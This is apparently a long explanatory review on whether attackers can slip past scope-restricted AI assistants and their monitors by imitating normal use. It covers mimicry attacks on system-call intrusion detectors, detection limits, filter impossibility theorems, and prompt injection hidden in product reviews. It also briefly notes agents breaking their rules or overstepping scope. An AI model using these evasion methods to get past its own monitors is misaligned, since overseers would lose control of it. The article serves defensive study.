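# Can attackers evade scope-restricted AI deployments by imitating legitimate use?

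## What a scope-restricted deployment is and how it is watched

A scope-restricted deployment is an AI system that an organisation sets up for a limited purpose, such as customer support, and that should refuse or block everything else. Its scope is the set of tasks and actions the organisation wants it to handle. Requests that belong to those tasks are in scope, and all others are out of scope. Most such systems now use a large language model, a program that is trained on enormous amounts of text and can converse about nearly anything, so the organisation has to add the restrictions. It often also adds a monitor, a separate system that reads requests, answers or actions and raises an alert or blocks them.

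Many of these deployments are agents, meaning the model can act as well as talk. It acts by calling tools, which are functions in other software, for instance to look up a booking. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes general-purpose agents, which have broad tools for open-ended work, from domain-specific agents, which have a fixed scope and only the tools it requires. Its example of a domain-specific agent is an airline's support agent that can look up or refund a ticket but cannot browse the internet or run its own code.

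An online shop might deploy an assistant that may look up orders, answer questions about products and deliveries, and issue refunds. *τ-bench* (2024) and its successor *τ²-Bench* (2025), two benchmarks (standard tests) for customer-service agents, include realistic rules for such an assistant. The retail agent in both may cancel or modify a pending order, return or exchange a delivered one, and change a customer's address. It must first identify the customer by email, or by name and zip code, even if the customer offers a user number. Before changing the database, it must list the details of the change and wait for an explicit yes. It refuses requests that break the policy and hands the customer to a human when a request requires actions it cannot take.

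Scope depends on more than topic. A question about black holes is out of scope because of its subject, but a question about a parcel may be in or out of scope depending on whose parcel it is. The policy in *τ-bench* requires the agent to refuse any request that concerns another user, even though a question about a neighbour's parcel can use exactly the same words as a question about one's own. A refund is in scope only after the agent has checked the user's identity and the user has said yes.

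Operators and researchers often leave this boundary vague. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents and found that 61% gave the agent no rules at all, while another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything unsafe, without defining "unsafe". In one benchmark for sales assistants, the designers expect the agent to refuse a question about whether a sales lead qualifies, as a breach of privacy, but to answer another question with almost the same wording. No single rule produces both results, so some apparent errors by a scoped system are disagreements about its scope.

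### Where an operator can enforce scope

The easiest place to set the restriction is the system prompt, a text that the operator writes and the model receives before every conversation. The retail policy above is an example. Nothing outside the model enforces these instructions. When Hong and colleagues put an airline agent's rules only in the prompt, GPT-5 broke at least one checkable rule in 20% of runs, and the older GPT-4o did so in 52%.

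Fine-tuning, a further round of training on chosen examples, builds the limit into the model itself. For *CantTalkAboutThis*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024) generated 1,080 conversations for narrow chatbots in nine fields and planted off-topic "distractors" in them. In one, a customer who has just booked a flight asks how to get a pilot's licence. In banking conversations, a field left out of the training, one NVIDIA model turned away 23% of distractors before training and 99% after. Another language model wrote those distractors, and the researchers concede that they were rather simple. All the models did worse on distractors written by two human experts, though the trained ones did only slightly worse.

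An operator can screen what goes into and comes out of the model with classifiers, trained models that sort each input or output into classes such as allowed and not allowed. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends a relevance classifier, which flags off-topic questions such as the height of the Empire State Building, and a safety classifier, which flags messages that try to override or extract the agent's instructions. Simple coded filters look for forbidden terms and overlong inputs, and further checks look for problems in the answer, such as personal data, before the user sees it. In the guide's diagram, a message has to pass the input checks before it reaches a refund agent. By default, however, OpenAI's software kit starts the agent while the checks are still running and stops it if one of them flags a problem. This makes chat replies faster, but an operator would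 want the checks to finish before the agent makes a payout.

A monitor can also judge the agent's actions, regardless of what the customer wrote. For the shop, this means reading each tool call and its arguments, and deciding whether a refund fits the task before it is issued. The monitor therefore needs to know what the task permits. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested language models on 143 out-of-scope and 84 authorised actions by programming agents. Every model missed fewer out-of-scope actions when it had a written statement of the scope. These statements were designed to be complete, but few real policies are. All the out-of-scope actions also arose from benign requests, so the result applies to agents that overstep. It doesn't show how well a monitor would do against an adaptive attacker, one who knows about the defence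 and adjusts to it.

The last layer is permissions on the tools. The refund function can reject any order that does not belong to the logged-in customer, or hold every refund above $50 for approval. These rules apply regardless of how the request is worded. OpenAI suggests rating each tool by the damage it could do and sending large refunds to a human. It does not expect any single layer to provide enough protection and recommends combining several.

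### Unusual behaviour and known bad behaviour

Computer security specialists were sorting wanted from unwanted behaviour long before language models existed. NIST's *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), a bulletin from the US standards institute, defines intrusion detection as monitoring events in a computer system or network for signs that someone is violating, or about to violate, its security or use policies. LIMSWiki's *Intrusion detection system* describes the two best-known methods. Signature detection flags activity that matches a description of known bad behaviour, such as a recorded attempt to exploit a flaw, while anomaly detection flags departures from a model of good traffic, which the detector often learns from data.

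A signature detector misses an attack that nobody has described yet. An anomaly detector can catch a new attack, but it also flags unusual behaviour that is innocent, such as the shop's customer who buys forty umbrellas for a wedding and returns thirty-eight. And it misses bad behaviour that looks ordinary, such as a single refund of a usual size on a stolen account.

AI safeguards divide in roughly the same way, though few are pure cases. Blocklists are the simplest form of signature detection. A safety classifier is similar because it is trained on known kinds of attack, although it can generalise somewhat beyond them. The relevance classifier is closer to anomaly detection because it compares a question with the allowed subject and needs no list of everything that is not allowed. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) goes further with a detector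 that learns only from in-scope texts. The detector records which internal features of a language model become active, layer by layer, as the model processes permitted texts, and learns which features tend to follow which. A new text receives a high anomaly score if its sequence of features is improbable given those patterns.

Fine-tuning with distractors falls between the two families because the model trains on examples of both wanted and unwanted turns. A system prompt that lists both permitted and prohibited tasks also falls between them. A monitor that compares an agent's actions with a written scope flags departures from a norm, as anomaly detection does, but because someone has declared that norm, it is easier to let through an action that is rare but permitted. Tool permissions belong to neither family, because they limit what can happen after a suspicious request without estimating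 whether the request is suspicious.

NIST's bulletin lists malware, outside intruders and authorised users who misuse their privileges among the causes of security incidents. Such authorised users start out looking normal. An outsider can try to get the same advantage with an imitation attack, which is harmful behaviour designed to look normal to the detector. Security researchers have called this a mimicry attack since 2002.

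### Three sources of trouble

Some people who take a chatbot off topic only want free help with other tasks. In 2026 developers noticed that the support bot of the restaurant chain Chipotle would answer programming questions and write code, and one of them connected it to a coding tool. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* quotes a cybercrime lawyer, Joseph DeMarco, who considered this off-topic use rather than hacking and compared it to taking too many free samples in a supermarket. Off-topic use can also embarrass a company, which can hurt it more than the computing bill. The Information's *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild* reported that Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, apologised to the clothing retailer Gap after someone got Gap's chatbot to discuss sex toys and Nazi Germany. EMARKETER's *Gap's AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand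 safety concerns* relays Sierra's account that the same person had tried the agents of more than a dozen clients, and that Sierra's abuse detection intercepted every attempt except the one on Gap, where the guardrails were misconfigured. If that is right, the episode is better evidence of the need for careful set-up than of the limits of detection.

A user with a harmful aim may make a request that the system exists to serve. In 2026 attackers used an AI-assisted account recovery system at Meta to obtain password resets for other people's Instagram accounts. Meta told Maine's attorney general in a filing that 20,225 people were affected, according to TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* (2026). The security news site Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the decisive step took place within the bot's standard password-reset flow. A relevance classifier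 would have correctly passed these requests as relevant, because resetting passwords was the bot's job. The flaw was that resets could go to email addresses with no link to the account.

This difference affects what evidence a detector has. If someone disguises a request for free Python code as a question about an order, a check on the shop assistant's output can still find the code. But if someone obtains another customer's refund, the output looks like the refunds the assistant routinely issues.

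The third source is an outsider who never talks to the assistant. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* describes prompt injection as untrusted text that enters an AI system and contains an attempt to override the system's instructions. The shop's assistant might come across such text in a product review while it answers an honest question. The customer's message is legitimate, so a classifier that reads only customers' messages would miss the attack. The evidence is in the review and in what the agent does next, perhaps issuing a refund that no one asked for.

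### How to measure a detector

Suppose the shop's assistant receives 10,000 requests in a week, 100 of them unwanted, and a classifier screens them all with the following (invented) results.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate requests | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The detection rate, which some papers call recall, is the share of attacks (here, unwanted requests) that the detector flags (90 of 100, or 90%). The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate cases that it flags (198 of 9,900, or 2%). Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks (90 of 288, or about 31%). More than two in three alerts concern an innocent customer, despite the low false-positive rate, because innocent customers far outnumber attackers.

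Precision therefore depends on how common attacks are. Distractors made up 11% of the turns in the conversations that Sreedhar and colleagues built. If 11% of requests were unwanted, the shop's classifier, unchanged, would have a precision of about 85%. Precision measured on a test set with many attacks is therefore a poor estimate of precision in a live system where attacks are rare.

The detection rate has a similar weakness, which matters more for imitation attacks. Suppose that 80 of the 100 unwanted requests asked for free programming help and 20 were false refund claims on other people's orders, worded like ordinary claims. If the classifier caught all 80 of the first kind and 10 of the second, its detection rate would be 90%. If the people seeking programming help then left and only the false claims remained, the rate would drop to 50% even though the classifier hadn't changed.

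These rates hold for one threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alert. Lowering it catches more attacks but also flags more legitimate customers. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds as the chance that the detector scores a random attack above a random legitimate case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms. One version of Shaheen and Mendelson's detector, trained on posts from internet discussion groups, had an AUROC of 0.92 at distinguishing those posts from film reviews. At the threshold that caught 95% of the reviews, it also flagged 62% of the posts it should have let through, too many for a shop to use it. On a set of requests to digital assistants, where the in-scope and out-of-scope cases are more alike, the same version had an AUROC of 0.74 and flagged 83% of the legitimate requests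 at the corresponding threshold.

The detector made its worst errors without anyone trying to fool it. Shaheen and Mendelson trained it on business news, treated science and technology news as out of scope, and looked at the out-of-scope stories it accepted most confidently. Most were about technology companies' earnings. When science and technology news was in scope and business news was not, it accepted business stories about software releases and telephone networks. These stories overlapped in content with the in-scope news, so the detector had little basis for telling them apart.

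An attacker has a reason to seek out that overlap. Whether an unwanted request or action looks like a wanted one depends on the system that judges it. A thief's refund claim and the rightful customer's may look identical to a classifier that reads one message at a time, but quite different to a monitor that also has the login history and last week's claims. Sometimes the detector fails to use a difference that is present in its input, but when its input contains no difference, no amount of training will help.

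## Theory: when a detector cannot tell an attack from normal use

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a one-line lemma that a monitor must treat two inputs alike if they look identical to it. For a particular detector, it is harder to work out whether an attacker can make an attack look identical to normal use, and how many attacks the detector can still catch if so.

### When accepted and harmful behaviour overlap

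*Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) studies detectors that watch system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. Such a detector reads a program's sequence of calls, called a trace. Let A be the set of traces that raise no alarm, and M the set of traces that achieve the attacker's goal. An undetected attack is possible exactly when A and M overlap (A ∩ M ≠ ∅).

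Stated this way, the condition is close to a tautology, but an empty overlap is a much stronger result than a good score on recorded attacks. M contains every sequence that has the harmful effect, including those nobody has recorded yet. For many detectors of the time, a computer could check whether the overlap was empty.

If the set of sequences the detector accepts (A) and the set that achieves the attacker's goal (M) are both regular languages, a program can check whether they overlap. A set of sequences is regular if it can be recognised by a finite automaton, a machine that reads one item at a time and whose only memory is which of a fixed number of states it is in. The detector that Wagner and Soto analysed compares every run of six consecutive system calls with a database of runs from normal use. Its verdict on each call depends only on that call and the five before it, so a finite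 automaton can reproduce it and A is regular. If the defender can also describe M with a finite automaton, a program can run the two automata together and search for a sequence that both accept. In Wagner and Soto's work, the automaton for A had a few thousand states and the one for M about half a dozen, and the search took less than a second.

A toy version for the shop assistant has four actions: check identity, look up an order, get the customer's confirmation and issue a refund. Suppose the detector raises an alarm whenever a refund does not come directly after a confirmation. It needs three states: the last action was a confirmation, it was something else, or the alarm has gone off. The harmful goal is a refund with no identity check before it. Tracking that also takes three states: no check yet, checked, and refunded without a check. This gives at most nine combinations, and a search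 through them finds "look up, confirm, refund", which achieves the goal without raising an alarm. If the operator makes the detector also track the identity check and raise an alarm at any refund without one, no sequence can achieve the goal undetected.

A defender can run this search before an attacker does. It either finds a route, which shows the operator a gap in the detector, or finishes without one, which proves that nothing in M gets through. It found a route past the detector that Wagner and Soto tested. The proof covers only the goals that someone has written down. Giffin, Jha and Miller (2006), in *Automated discovery of mimicry attacks*, reduced this dependence by describing the goal as an unsafe state of the operating system and searching for any accepted sequence that leads there. For the shop, a defender would specify "a refund has gone to someone other than the buyer" without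 listing the ways it could happen.

### What the detector records

Suppose the shop's detector logs the names of the tool calls but not the amounts. A $40 refund on a $40 order then leaves the same record as a $400 refund on the same order. By Mahran's lemma, the detector must accept both or flag both, so it can exclude the wrong refund only by flagging every refund. If it also records the refund amount and the order total, it can distinguish the two sessions. The operator can then remove the $400 refund from A without flagging honest customers.

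Similarly, Mahran shows that adding a monitor improves the whole set's ability to distinguish inputs exactly when the new monitor separates two inputs that no existing monitor separates. Ten more classifiers that read the same tool names would not help distinguish amounts. But monitors with different blind spots can distinguish more together than any of them can alone. For example, if one monitor reads only refund amounts and another reads only order totals, comparing their readings can identify a refund that exceeds its order.

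Wagner and Soto likewise recommended that detectors look at the arguments of system calls and at which calls fail, and that the database of normal behaviour be as small and precise as possible. *Mimicry Resilient Program Behavior Modeling with LSTM based Branch Models* (2018) makes a similar case for a detector that follows the branches a program takes. Imitation remains possible in theory, but the paper argues, without proving it, that such a detailed record would severely limit what an imitation attack could do in practice.

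Recording more detail can also increase false alarms, as Inoue and Somayaji (2006) explain in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?*. They call some of the states a running program can be in "safe". A detector observes only a few features of the program's state, so when it accepts one observation, it accepts every state that would produce it. Missed attacks are unsafe states that the detector accepts, and false alarms are safe states that it rejects. A change that reduces one often increases the other. A detector that learns from observed behaviour needs more training as it records more features, because more of what honest users do is new to it. Among the learned detectors that Inoue and Somayaji compared, false-positive rates seemed to rise roughly with the number of situations each could distinguish, though they warn that the published data make this hard to establish.

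They also compared learned detectors with detectors that define normal behavior from the program's own code. Because the second kind allows every path in the code, it almost never flags legitimate use, but it also misses at least as many imitation attacks as a learned detector that uses the same features. It also misses any attack that uses a path the programmers included by mistake. The password resets at Meta, made through the bot's standard flow, seem to be such a case.

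Inoue and Somayaji thought the field worried too much about imitation. They judged that only one of the attacks tested in the 1996 paper that introduced system-call monitoring could reasonably have become an imitation attack. Most of the others exploited coding errors or unneeded features. They proposed combining several simple detectors that each monitor something different, which fits Mahran's later result about added monitors.

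### How many attacks a detector can catch

An overlap between A and M shows that some attack can get through, but not how many will. For that one needs the probabilities of different observations under normal use and under attack. The total variation distance between the two is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one set of observations. It runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, state the resulting limit for detectors of machine-written text, but it holds for any two sources:

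detection rate ≤ false-positive rate + total variation distance

A detector flags some set of observations. Its detection rate is the probability of that set under attack, and its false-positive rate is the probability of the same set under normal use. The total variation distance between the attack and normal-use distributions is, by definition, the largest possible gap between these two rates.

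Suppose the shop's detector can distinguish just three types of session, in these (invented) proportions.

| Session type | Normal users | Attackers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about an order | 60% | 20% | −40 points |
| Exchange | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Refund | 10% | 50% | +40 points |

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, here (0.4 + 0 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.4. A shop that tolerates false alarms on 10% of legitimate sessions can therefore catch at most 50% of attacks, which it does by flagging every refund session. No algorithm could do better with this information, because the remaining attacks are in session types that are at least as common among legitimate sessions as among attacks. Flagging those sessions would catch fewer attacks per false alarm than flagging refunds does.

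*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) gives the corresponding ceiling for AUROC. The ceiling is ½ + V − V²/2, where V is the distance, or 0.82 in this example. The best detector for these three session types reaches 0.76, so detectors cannot always reach the ceiling, although the paper constructs a case where one does.

If attackers change their mix to 60/30/10, the distance falls to zero. A detector with a 10% false-positive rate then catches 10% of attacks, the same as flagging sessions at random.

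The ceiling on detection rises when a detector can judge several sessions from one source together. Chakraborty and colleagues show that, for independent samples, the distance between the combined observations approaches 1 exponentially fast as their number grows. In the shop example, the distance rises from 0.4 for one session to 0.56 for two and about 0.65 for three, so at 10% false positives the ceiling rises from 50% to 66% and then 75%. This favors a stateful monitor, which remembers earlier requests or actions and judges them together. But the monitor has to know which sessions belong together, and if the two mixes are identical, the distance stays at zero no matter how many sessions it collects.

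### What imitation costs the attacker

In the example, an attacker who copies the normal mix gets 10 refunds per 100 sessions instead of 50. The bound does not reflect this loss because it counts sessions regardless of their value. A shop that could afford to have staff check every refund would review only 10% of its normal traffic and still cover every session in which the attacker gets money. The classifier could not tell the false claims from the true ones, but the staff might have other evidence.

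Wagner and Soto similarly point out that an attacker can wait for a moment when the harmful sequence will pass as normal, but that moment may never come if the database is precise enough. The attacker has to get past the detector and reach the goal with the same behaviour, and each additional check leaves fewer ways to do both.

A narrow enough scope leaves no overlap between permitted use and attack. An assistant that can only read out the delivery date of the logged-in customer's own order cannot be part of a refund theft, however normal the conversation looks, because nothing it can do moves money. A refund tool can come close to this. If it refunds only the card that made the purchase, and never more than the price paid, a thief with a stolen login can only send the owner's money back to the owner. A customer who falsely reports a lost parcel can still profit. The overlap can therefore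 be empty for one harmful goal and not for another, which is a reason to examine each goal separately.

Two theorems from 2026 give conditions under which a monitor is enough to stop attacks. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove that a monitor can block every forbidden action without blocking any permitted one if the operator can specify the forbidden actions and the monitor observes every action and can stop it before it happens. For example, an operator could forbid refunds above $50 without approval. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that injections are harmless, whatever the agent's plan, if a monitor silently denies every tool call an injection could make, starting when the agent first reads untrusted text. The basic theorem covers injections that make a single call. For injected programs, the same restriction is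 enough only inside a sandbox, an isolated environment.

For the shop, this would mean an assistant loses the refund tool once it has read a product review. An honest customer who asks about reviews and then wants a refund would have to start again or wait for a human. Only some shops would accept that, but the guarantee does not depend on recognising a malicious review.

### Why the overlap test does not carry over to language models

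The test of 2002 needs a description of A that a computer can search. For a classifier built on a language model, A is every text that scores below a threshold, and nobody can list those texts. Even deciding whether any such text exists is hard. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) analyses this problem for transformer encoders, a type of network common in text classifiers. For the idealised encoders that theorists usually study, no algorithm can decide in every case whether an encoder accepts any input. With the fixed-width arithmetic of real computers, the question becomes decidable, but in some settings it is at least as hard as problems whose solutions take exponentially long to check. Finding an accepted input that is also harmful is no easier in general.

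Defining M is the bigger obstacle. Wagner and Soto could do it because the effects of system calls are documented. No formal rule identifies the sentences that serve a fraud, and often the sentence alone doesn't contain enough information to tell. For example, whether "my parcel never arrived" belongs to M depends on whether the parcel arrived.

Tool calls are a partial exception. An agent with a few tools produces a sequence of named actions, much as a program produces system calls, so an operator can search the order of those actions for gaps in the rules around the model, as in the toy example. The search can't cover the model's judgment about whether a customer's story is true.

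### What the theorems about filters assume

Researchers cannot test a given filter exhaustively, so they have tried to prove what filters can do in general. They have proved several impossibility theorems since 2025, and how much these matter for a shop depends on the theorems' assumptions.

Filters are usually smaller and faster than the models they protect. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones. They assume that innocent prompts are varied and that time-lock puzzles exist, which are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve. The proof uses a specially constructed model, which they concede may behave in a contrived way. They argue that contrived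 weaknesses can still become real ones, citing the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had looked like a theoretical edge case. The theorem leaves open whether any particular deployment uses such a model. Narrow scope also weakens the assumption about variety, because if customers can only choose among ten buttons, there are very few innocent prompts for a harmful one to imitate.

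In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove that a filter that rewrites prompts cannot do all three of the following: treat similar prompts similarly, leave every safe prompt unchanged and make every output safe. The proof assumes that the space of prompts is connected, meaning all in one piece. Roughly, the safe region then has an edge that lies outside it, and a filter that changes nothing up to that edge and makes no sudden jumps must also leave some prompts on the edge unchanged. The basic theorem shows only that a borderline prompt gets through. Showing that a whole region of unsafe prompts gets through requires the further assumption that risk rises steeply beyond the edge. The result does not cover hard blocklists, classifiers that reject prompts, output filters or human review. Most businesses would readily use a filter that makes sudden jumps, such as one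 that replaces every suspicious message with a fixed refusal.

Defending against prompt injection is hard if a model cannot separate the operator's instructions from text that strangers wrote. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) measure the difference between the model's internal representations of the two using the total variation distance, V. If each source is equally likely, the lowest possible error in telling them apart is ½(1 − V), which is zero only if the representations never overlap. Representations of single words do overlap, because the model turns "refund" into the same list of numbers whoever wrote it. Deeper in the model, where context changes those numbers, Pant and colleagues assume this overlap without proving it. The minimum error could also be tiny, since it is only 0.5% when V is 0.99.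 Their theorem requires that trusted and untrusted text share one processing path with no enforced separation, and that this path produces the decisions about tools. It does not apply if separate software authorises the tool calls.

Amer and colleagues give the most general result. If a model can produce every finite string of text, an error-free filter exists exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always correctly determine whether an output breaks it. A ban on listed phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would do harm when run is not, so any filter for it must misjudge infinitely many outputs. If the length of replies is limited, the model can no longer produce every string, and an error-free filter exists in principle, though no general method can find it. The theorem does not set a minimum on how often a filter errs in ordinary use.

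Low average error may offer little protection when an adversary picks the cases, as Amer and colleagues also show. If attackers account for a share α of uses, succeed with probability σ and cause a loss of at least λ each time, the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, however accurate the filter is on everyone else. If 100 of the shop's 10,000 weekly requests come from attackers, one in five of those succeeds, and each success costs $200, the shop loses $4,000 a week.

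The shop can therefore avoid each of these impossibility results, at least formally, by capping the length of replies, rejecting prompts instead of rewriting them, or authorising refunds in separate software. None of these measures helps if a true story and a false one look the same. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) prove a theorem about this case that requires much weaker assumptions. If an agent, after all its checks, cannot distinguish a situation where an action is appropriate from one where an attacker has made it look appropriate, it must act with the same probability p in both. It then carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates always add up to 100%.

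Whether such a pair exists in a deployment depends on what the agent can verify. Despite the paper's title, the theorem does not establish that every deployment has one. A shop assistant that has only the customer's word about a missing parcel faces the full trade-off. If it can look up the carrier's delivery scan, it can separate some false claims from true ones. The claims that remain ambiguous are about parcels that the carrier recorded as delivered but someone may have taken from the doorstep.

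## Experiments on intrusion detectors

Wagner and Soto tried their search on a working detector. It belonged to a family that began with *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996), which proposed that a computer could learn its own normal behaviour and treat everything else as foreign, roughly as the immune system tells the body's own cells from invaders.

### Learning normal behaviour from short windows

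The detector monitors programs that run with high privileges, such as sendmail, which delivers email. Complete runs of such a program are almost never identical, but over short stretches its system calls follow a very regular order. The detector slides a window, typically six calls long, along the calls and stores in a database which calls follow which within it. Later it slides the same window along new activity and counts mismatches, which are combinations not in the database. It ignores the calls' arguments (such as which file a program opens), their timing, and whatever the program does between them.

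The shop assistant example shows why the length of the window matters. Suppose the detector was trained on two kinds of session. In one, the assistant checked the customer's identity, looked up the order, got a confirmation and issued a refund. In the other, it looked up an order and answered a question. A new session then goes from a look-up to a confirmation to a refund, with no identity check. If the window covers two steps, counting the start of a session as a step, the detector finds no mismatch, because every pair of consecutive steps occurred in training. If the window covers three, the detector finds a mismatch, because no training session began with a look-up followed by a confirmation.

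Forrest and colleagues built a database for sendmail by sending 112 test messages with as many normal variations as possible and recording over 1.5 million calls. With a window of six, the database had only about 1,500 entries. They estimated that it covered one in two million of the possible patterns, but noted that sendmail probably could not produce many of the others. When they checked other common programs against this database, about 5% to 32% of the sequences were abnormal. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998), Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji found that short sequences also separated normal from abnormal behaviour in several other common programs.

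Looking back at this work in *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji (2008) call six a good minimum window length. Shorter windows need a smaller database and less training, but they are easier to evade and give a weaker signal of an attack. Tan and Maxion questioned the choice of six in a 2002 study of window length. Goyal, Han and colleagues, in *Sometimes, You Aren’t What You Do*, summarise the concern that researchers had picked an arbitrarily small number based on anecdotal tests. A detector with a window of six cannot detect an irregularity that shows only across seven calls.

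Normal behaviour also varied widely between sites. Of the distinct sequences that a printing program produced at MIT, only 29% also appeared in the same program's profile at the University of New Mexico. Forrest and colleagues regard this variation as a protection, since an attack that looks normal at one site may look odd at another, but it means that each site has to build its own profile of normal use. Many of the anomalies they found were harmless faults, such as failed print jobs and mail forwarded in a loop.

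According to the 1996 paper, the method would have difficulty detecting an intruder who has obtained a valid password and poses as its owner.

### The test of 2002

Wagner and Soto attacked a detector called pH, short for process homeostasis. *Operating System Stability and Security through Process Homeostasis* (Somayaji, 2002) describes it as an extension to the Linux operating system that detects unusual program behaviour and slows it down. The delay doubles with every mismatched window among the last 128 calls, so ten mismatches multiply it by 1,024. A legitimate program with one mismatch therefore runs almost as before, while an attack that causes many slows almost to a stop.

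Wagner and Soto chose pH because it was the only such detector whose source code they could get. They trained it for two days on a file-transfer server, using hundreds of large downloads. Then they picked a published attack on that server more or less at random and confirmed that pH detected it. Finally, they ran their search for a version of the attack that pH would accept.

The search found no accepted sequence for the original attack. That attack relied on three system calls that nothing in the database of normal behaviour led to, so every version of it would have caused mismatches. Wagner and Soto then changed the attack by hand, keeping a similar harmful effect but removing its dependence on those three calls. The search found an accepted sequence for the changed attack. This sequence caused no mismatches, so no alarm threshold would have caught it and pH would not have slowed it down.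 Once they had written the software, this took them a few hours.

The failed first search is as informative as the successful second one. pH ruled out every variant of the original attack that the search covered, so a test limited to that attack would have rated pH as secure, even though an attacker who cared only about the result had another way to get it.

Wagner and Soto acknowledge that they tested only one attack, one vulnerable program, one system configuration and one detector, pH. They never turned the sequence into a working attack or ran it against a machine that pH protected. They checked it against the learned database with stide, a related detector that is stricter than pH, so pH should accept whatever stide accepts. They considered this "enough to establish the presence of a risk" but too little to estimate its size.

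One of Wagner and Soto's two assumptions in the attacker's favour is that the attacker knows most of the database, because machines with the same software and settings should produce similar ones. The figures from MIT and New Mexico suggest that they do not always do so. Wagner and Soto reply that an attacker needs to know only part of the database, but they did not measure how well anyone could predict even that part, or how much the differences between sites would hinder an attacker.

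They also supposed that the attacker can take control of the program without being noticed, and their sequence begins only after that. Some break-ins do leave no trace in the system calls, but Forrest and colleagues note that many attacks make a program run code it rarely uses, which produces unusual calls. An attacker who later imitates normal behaviour perfectly can therefore still set off the alarm while breaking in. For the shop, the equivalent would be a thief whose refund claim looks ordinary but who needed forty password attempts to log in. A study that tests only the claim would miss those attempts, which are the best chance of catching him.

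Besides recommending the richer records and smaller databases described earlier, they asked that every proposal for a new detector include a detailed analysis of how well it resists evasion, and that its designers publish a full implementation so that others can attack it. They had wanted to examine several other detectors but could not because no code was available.

### Recording more about each call

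The detectors of the 1990s ignored system call arguments to stay fast and simple, so they could not tell a program that opens a harmless file from one that opens the password file. In *Anomalous System Call Detection*, Mutz, Valeur and colleagues built a detector that ignores the order of the calls and learns which arguments are normal for each program and type of call.

One of its models concerns the length of text arguments such as file names. The detector learns the average length μ and the variance σ² from normal use. If a new argument has a length l above the average, the detector gives it the score

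p(l) = σ² / (l − μ)²

This formula comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far from its average, whatever its distribution. Suppose, for illustration, that file names average 20 characters with a variance of 25. A name of 40 characters scores 25/400, or about 6%, and one of 120 characters scores 25/10,000, or 0.25%. Other models score other features, such as how often different characters occur, and a Bayesian network (a method for combining uncertain evidence) merges the scores into one decision.

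Copying only the order of the calls does not help an attacker evade such a detector. But Mutz and colleagues state that the detector works only if the attack shows up in the calls' arguments and those arguments differ substantially from normal ones. A shop that scored refunds this way would flag a $400 refund when the average is $40, but not a $40 refund to the wrong person.

Mutz and colleagues report promising results on recorded attacks, including some that earlier detectors had missed, and on data from a real internet server. But they chose the detector's features after studying a large set of known attacks, so good results on known attacks are weaker evidence about attackers who know which features it uses. They concede that future attacks could look normal on every one of those features.

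Gao, Reiter and Song (2004), in *On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection*, measured how much a more detailed record restricts an attacker. They varied what the detector records with each call, whether it handles calls singly or in groups, and how many earlier calls it considers. The most detailed version recorded return addresses, which show the chain of functions that led to the call. They trained detectors for four server programs on four to nine million calls, then searched exhaustively for the shortest sequence of calls that would achieve one common harmful goal undetected.

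Without a detector to evade, the attacker needs at most six system calls to achieve the goal. On one version of the Apache web server, evading a detector that checked return addresses and stored one earlier step took at least 28. When the detector stored two earlier steps, no sequence of calls could achieve the goal undetected. Collecting the addresses slowed compiling the Linux kernel, a demanding task, by just under 6%. Gao and colleagues concluded that detectors should always check return addresses.

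This is probably the best result for the defence in the older literature, and it holds even if the return addresses are forged. Gao and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls the watched program can forge these addresses, because they are stored in the program's memory. Their search already assumed such an attacker. The forged addresses still had to fit a sequence that the detector accepts, and when the detector remembered two steps, no such sequence achieved the attacker's goal. To make forgery harder, Gao and colleagues proposed randomisation, which arranges the program's code differently in memory so that an attacker doesn't know which addresses to forge. They call this "not foolproof" because an attacker who can read the running program's memory could find the addresses there, though the attack would become considerably more complicated.

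The study reports the benefit of a detailed record and the computing time it takes, but it did not measure false alarms on innocent users. Its method relies on the assumption that training covered all normal behaviour, which an operator can't assume.

*SoK* (2026), a review of how detectors reason about the order of events, distinguishes imitation from tampering with the records. In an imitation attack, the records can be accurate, but the detector draws the wrong conclusion from them. If an attacker deletes or falsifies records, even sound reasoning can lead to a wrong conclusion. Forged information remains a problem because most recent detectors assume that the records have not been tampered with.

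### Detectors that read graphs of events

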